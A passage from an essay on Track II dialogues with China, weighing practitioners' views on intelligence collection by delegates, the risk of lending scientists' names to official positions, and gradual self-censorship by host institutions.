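Some practitioners think hosts should worry less. The former official in DefenseScoop's article assumed that every meeting included somebody whose job was to collect information on the Americans. He didn't mind, because he wanted Beijing to hear what they said and thought an intelligence report would get it there faster. Jargad argues that hosts learn what the Party considers important even when Chinese delegates present a set narrative, and that the channel still works when official relations are bad. The organisers of the European exchanges say that the talks sometimes let each side notice shifts in the other's policy before those shifts were complete (European Policy Centre's *EU–China relations at a crossroads, Vol.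 V*).

All of these people run such exchanges or study them for institutions that hold them. Several of the Hoover analysts had concluded the opposite. One had moved away from Track II because the Chinese side offered little beyond "the Xi catechism", even in private. Others complained that Americans supplied the information while their visitors worked through lists of questions apparently written in Beijing. Those interviews date from 2018, and candour can rise and fall over the years, as it did in the nuclear talks described earlier.

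Listening to an official position does little harm and may be useful. Signing one is different, because a scientist's name is useful to a ministry only while people believe that the scientist decides what to sign. A host can therefore give the ambassador time to deliver her message and still keep her sentence out of the joint statement unless the other participants would have written it anyway. This tolerance doesn't extend to hidden sponsors, false affiliations or threats, which fall under the British definition of interference.

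Hosts can also concede more over time without noticing. According to the Hoover chapter, at least one American think tank with a centre in China or Hong Kong sometimes avoided sensitive subjects in public events there because it feared for its presence in the region, so nobody had to steer it. A dialogue that needs Beijing's goodwill for its next meeting, or a grant from Washington, is in much the same position. It is safest for hosts to decide which guests and subjects are not negotiable before they send the first invitation, when they have no series to lose.
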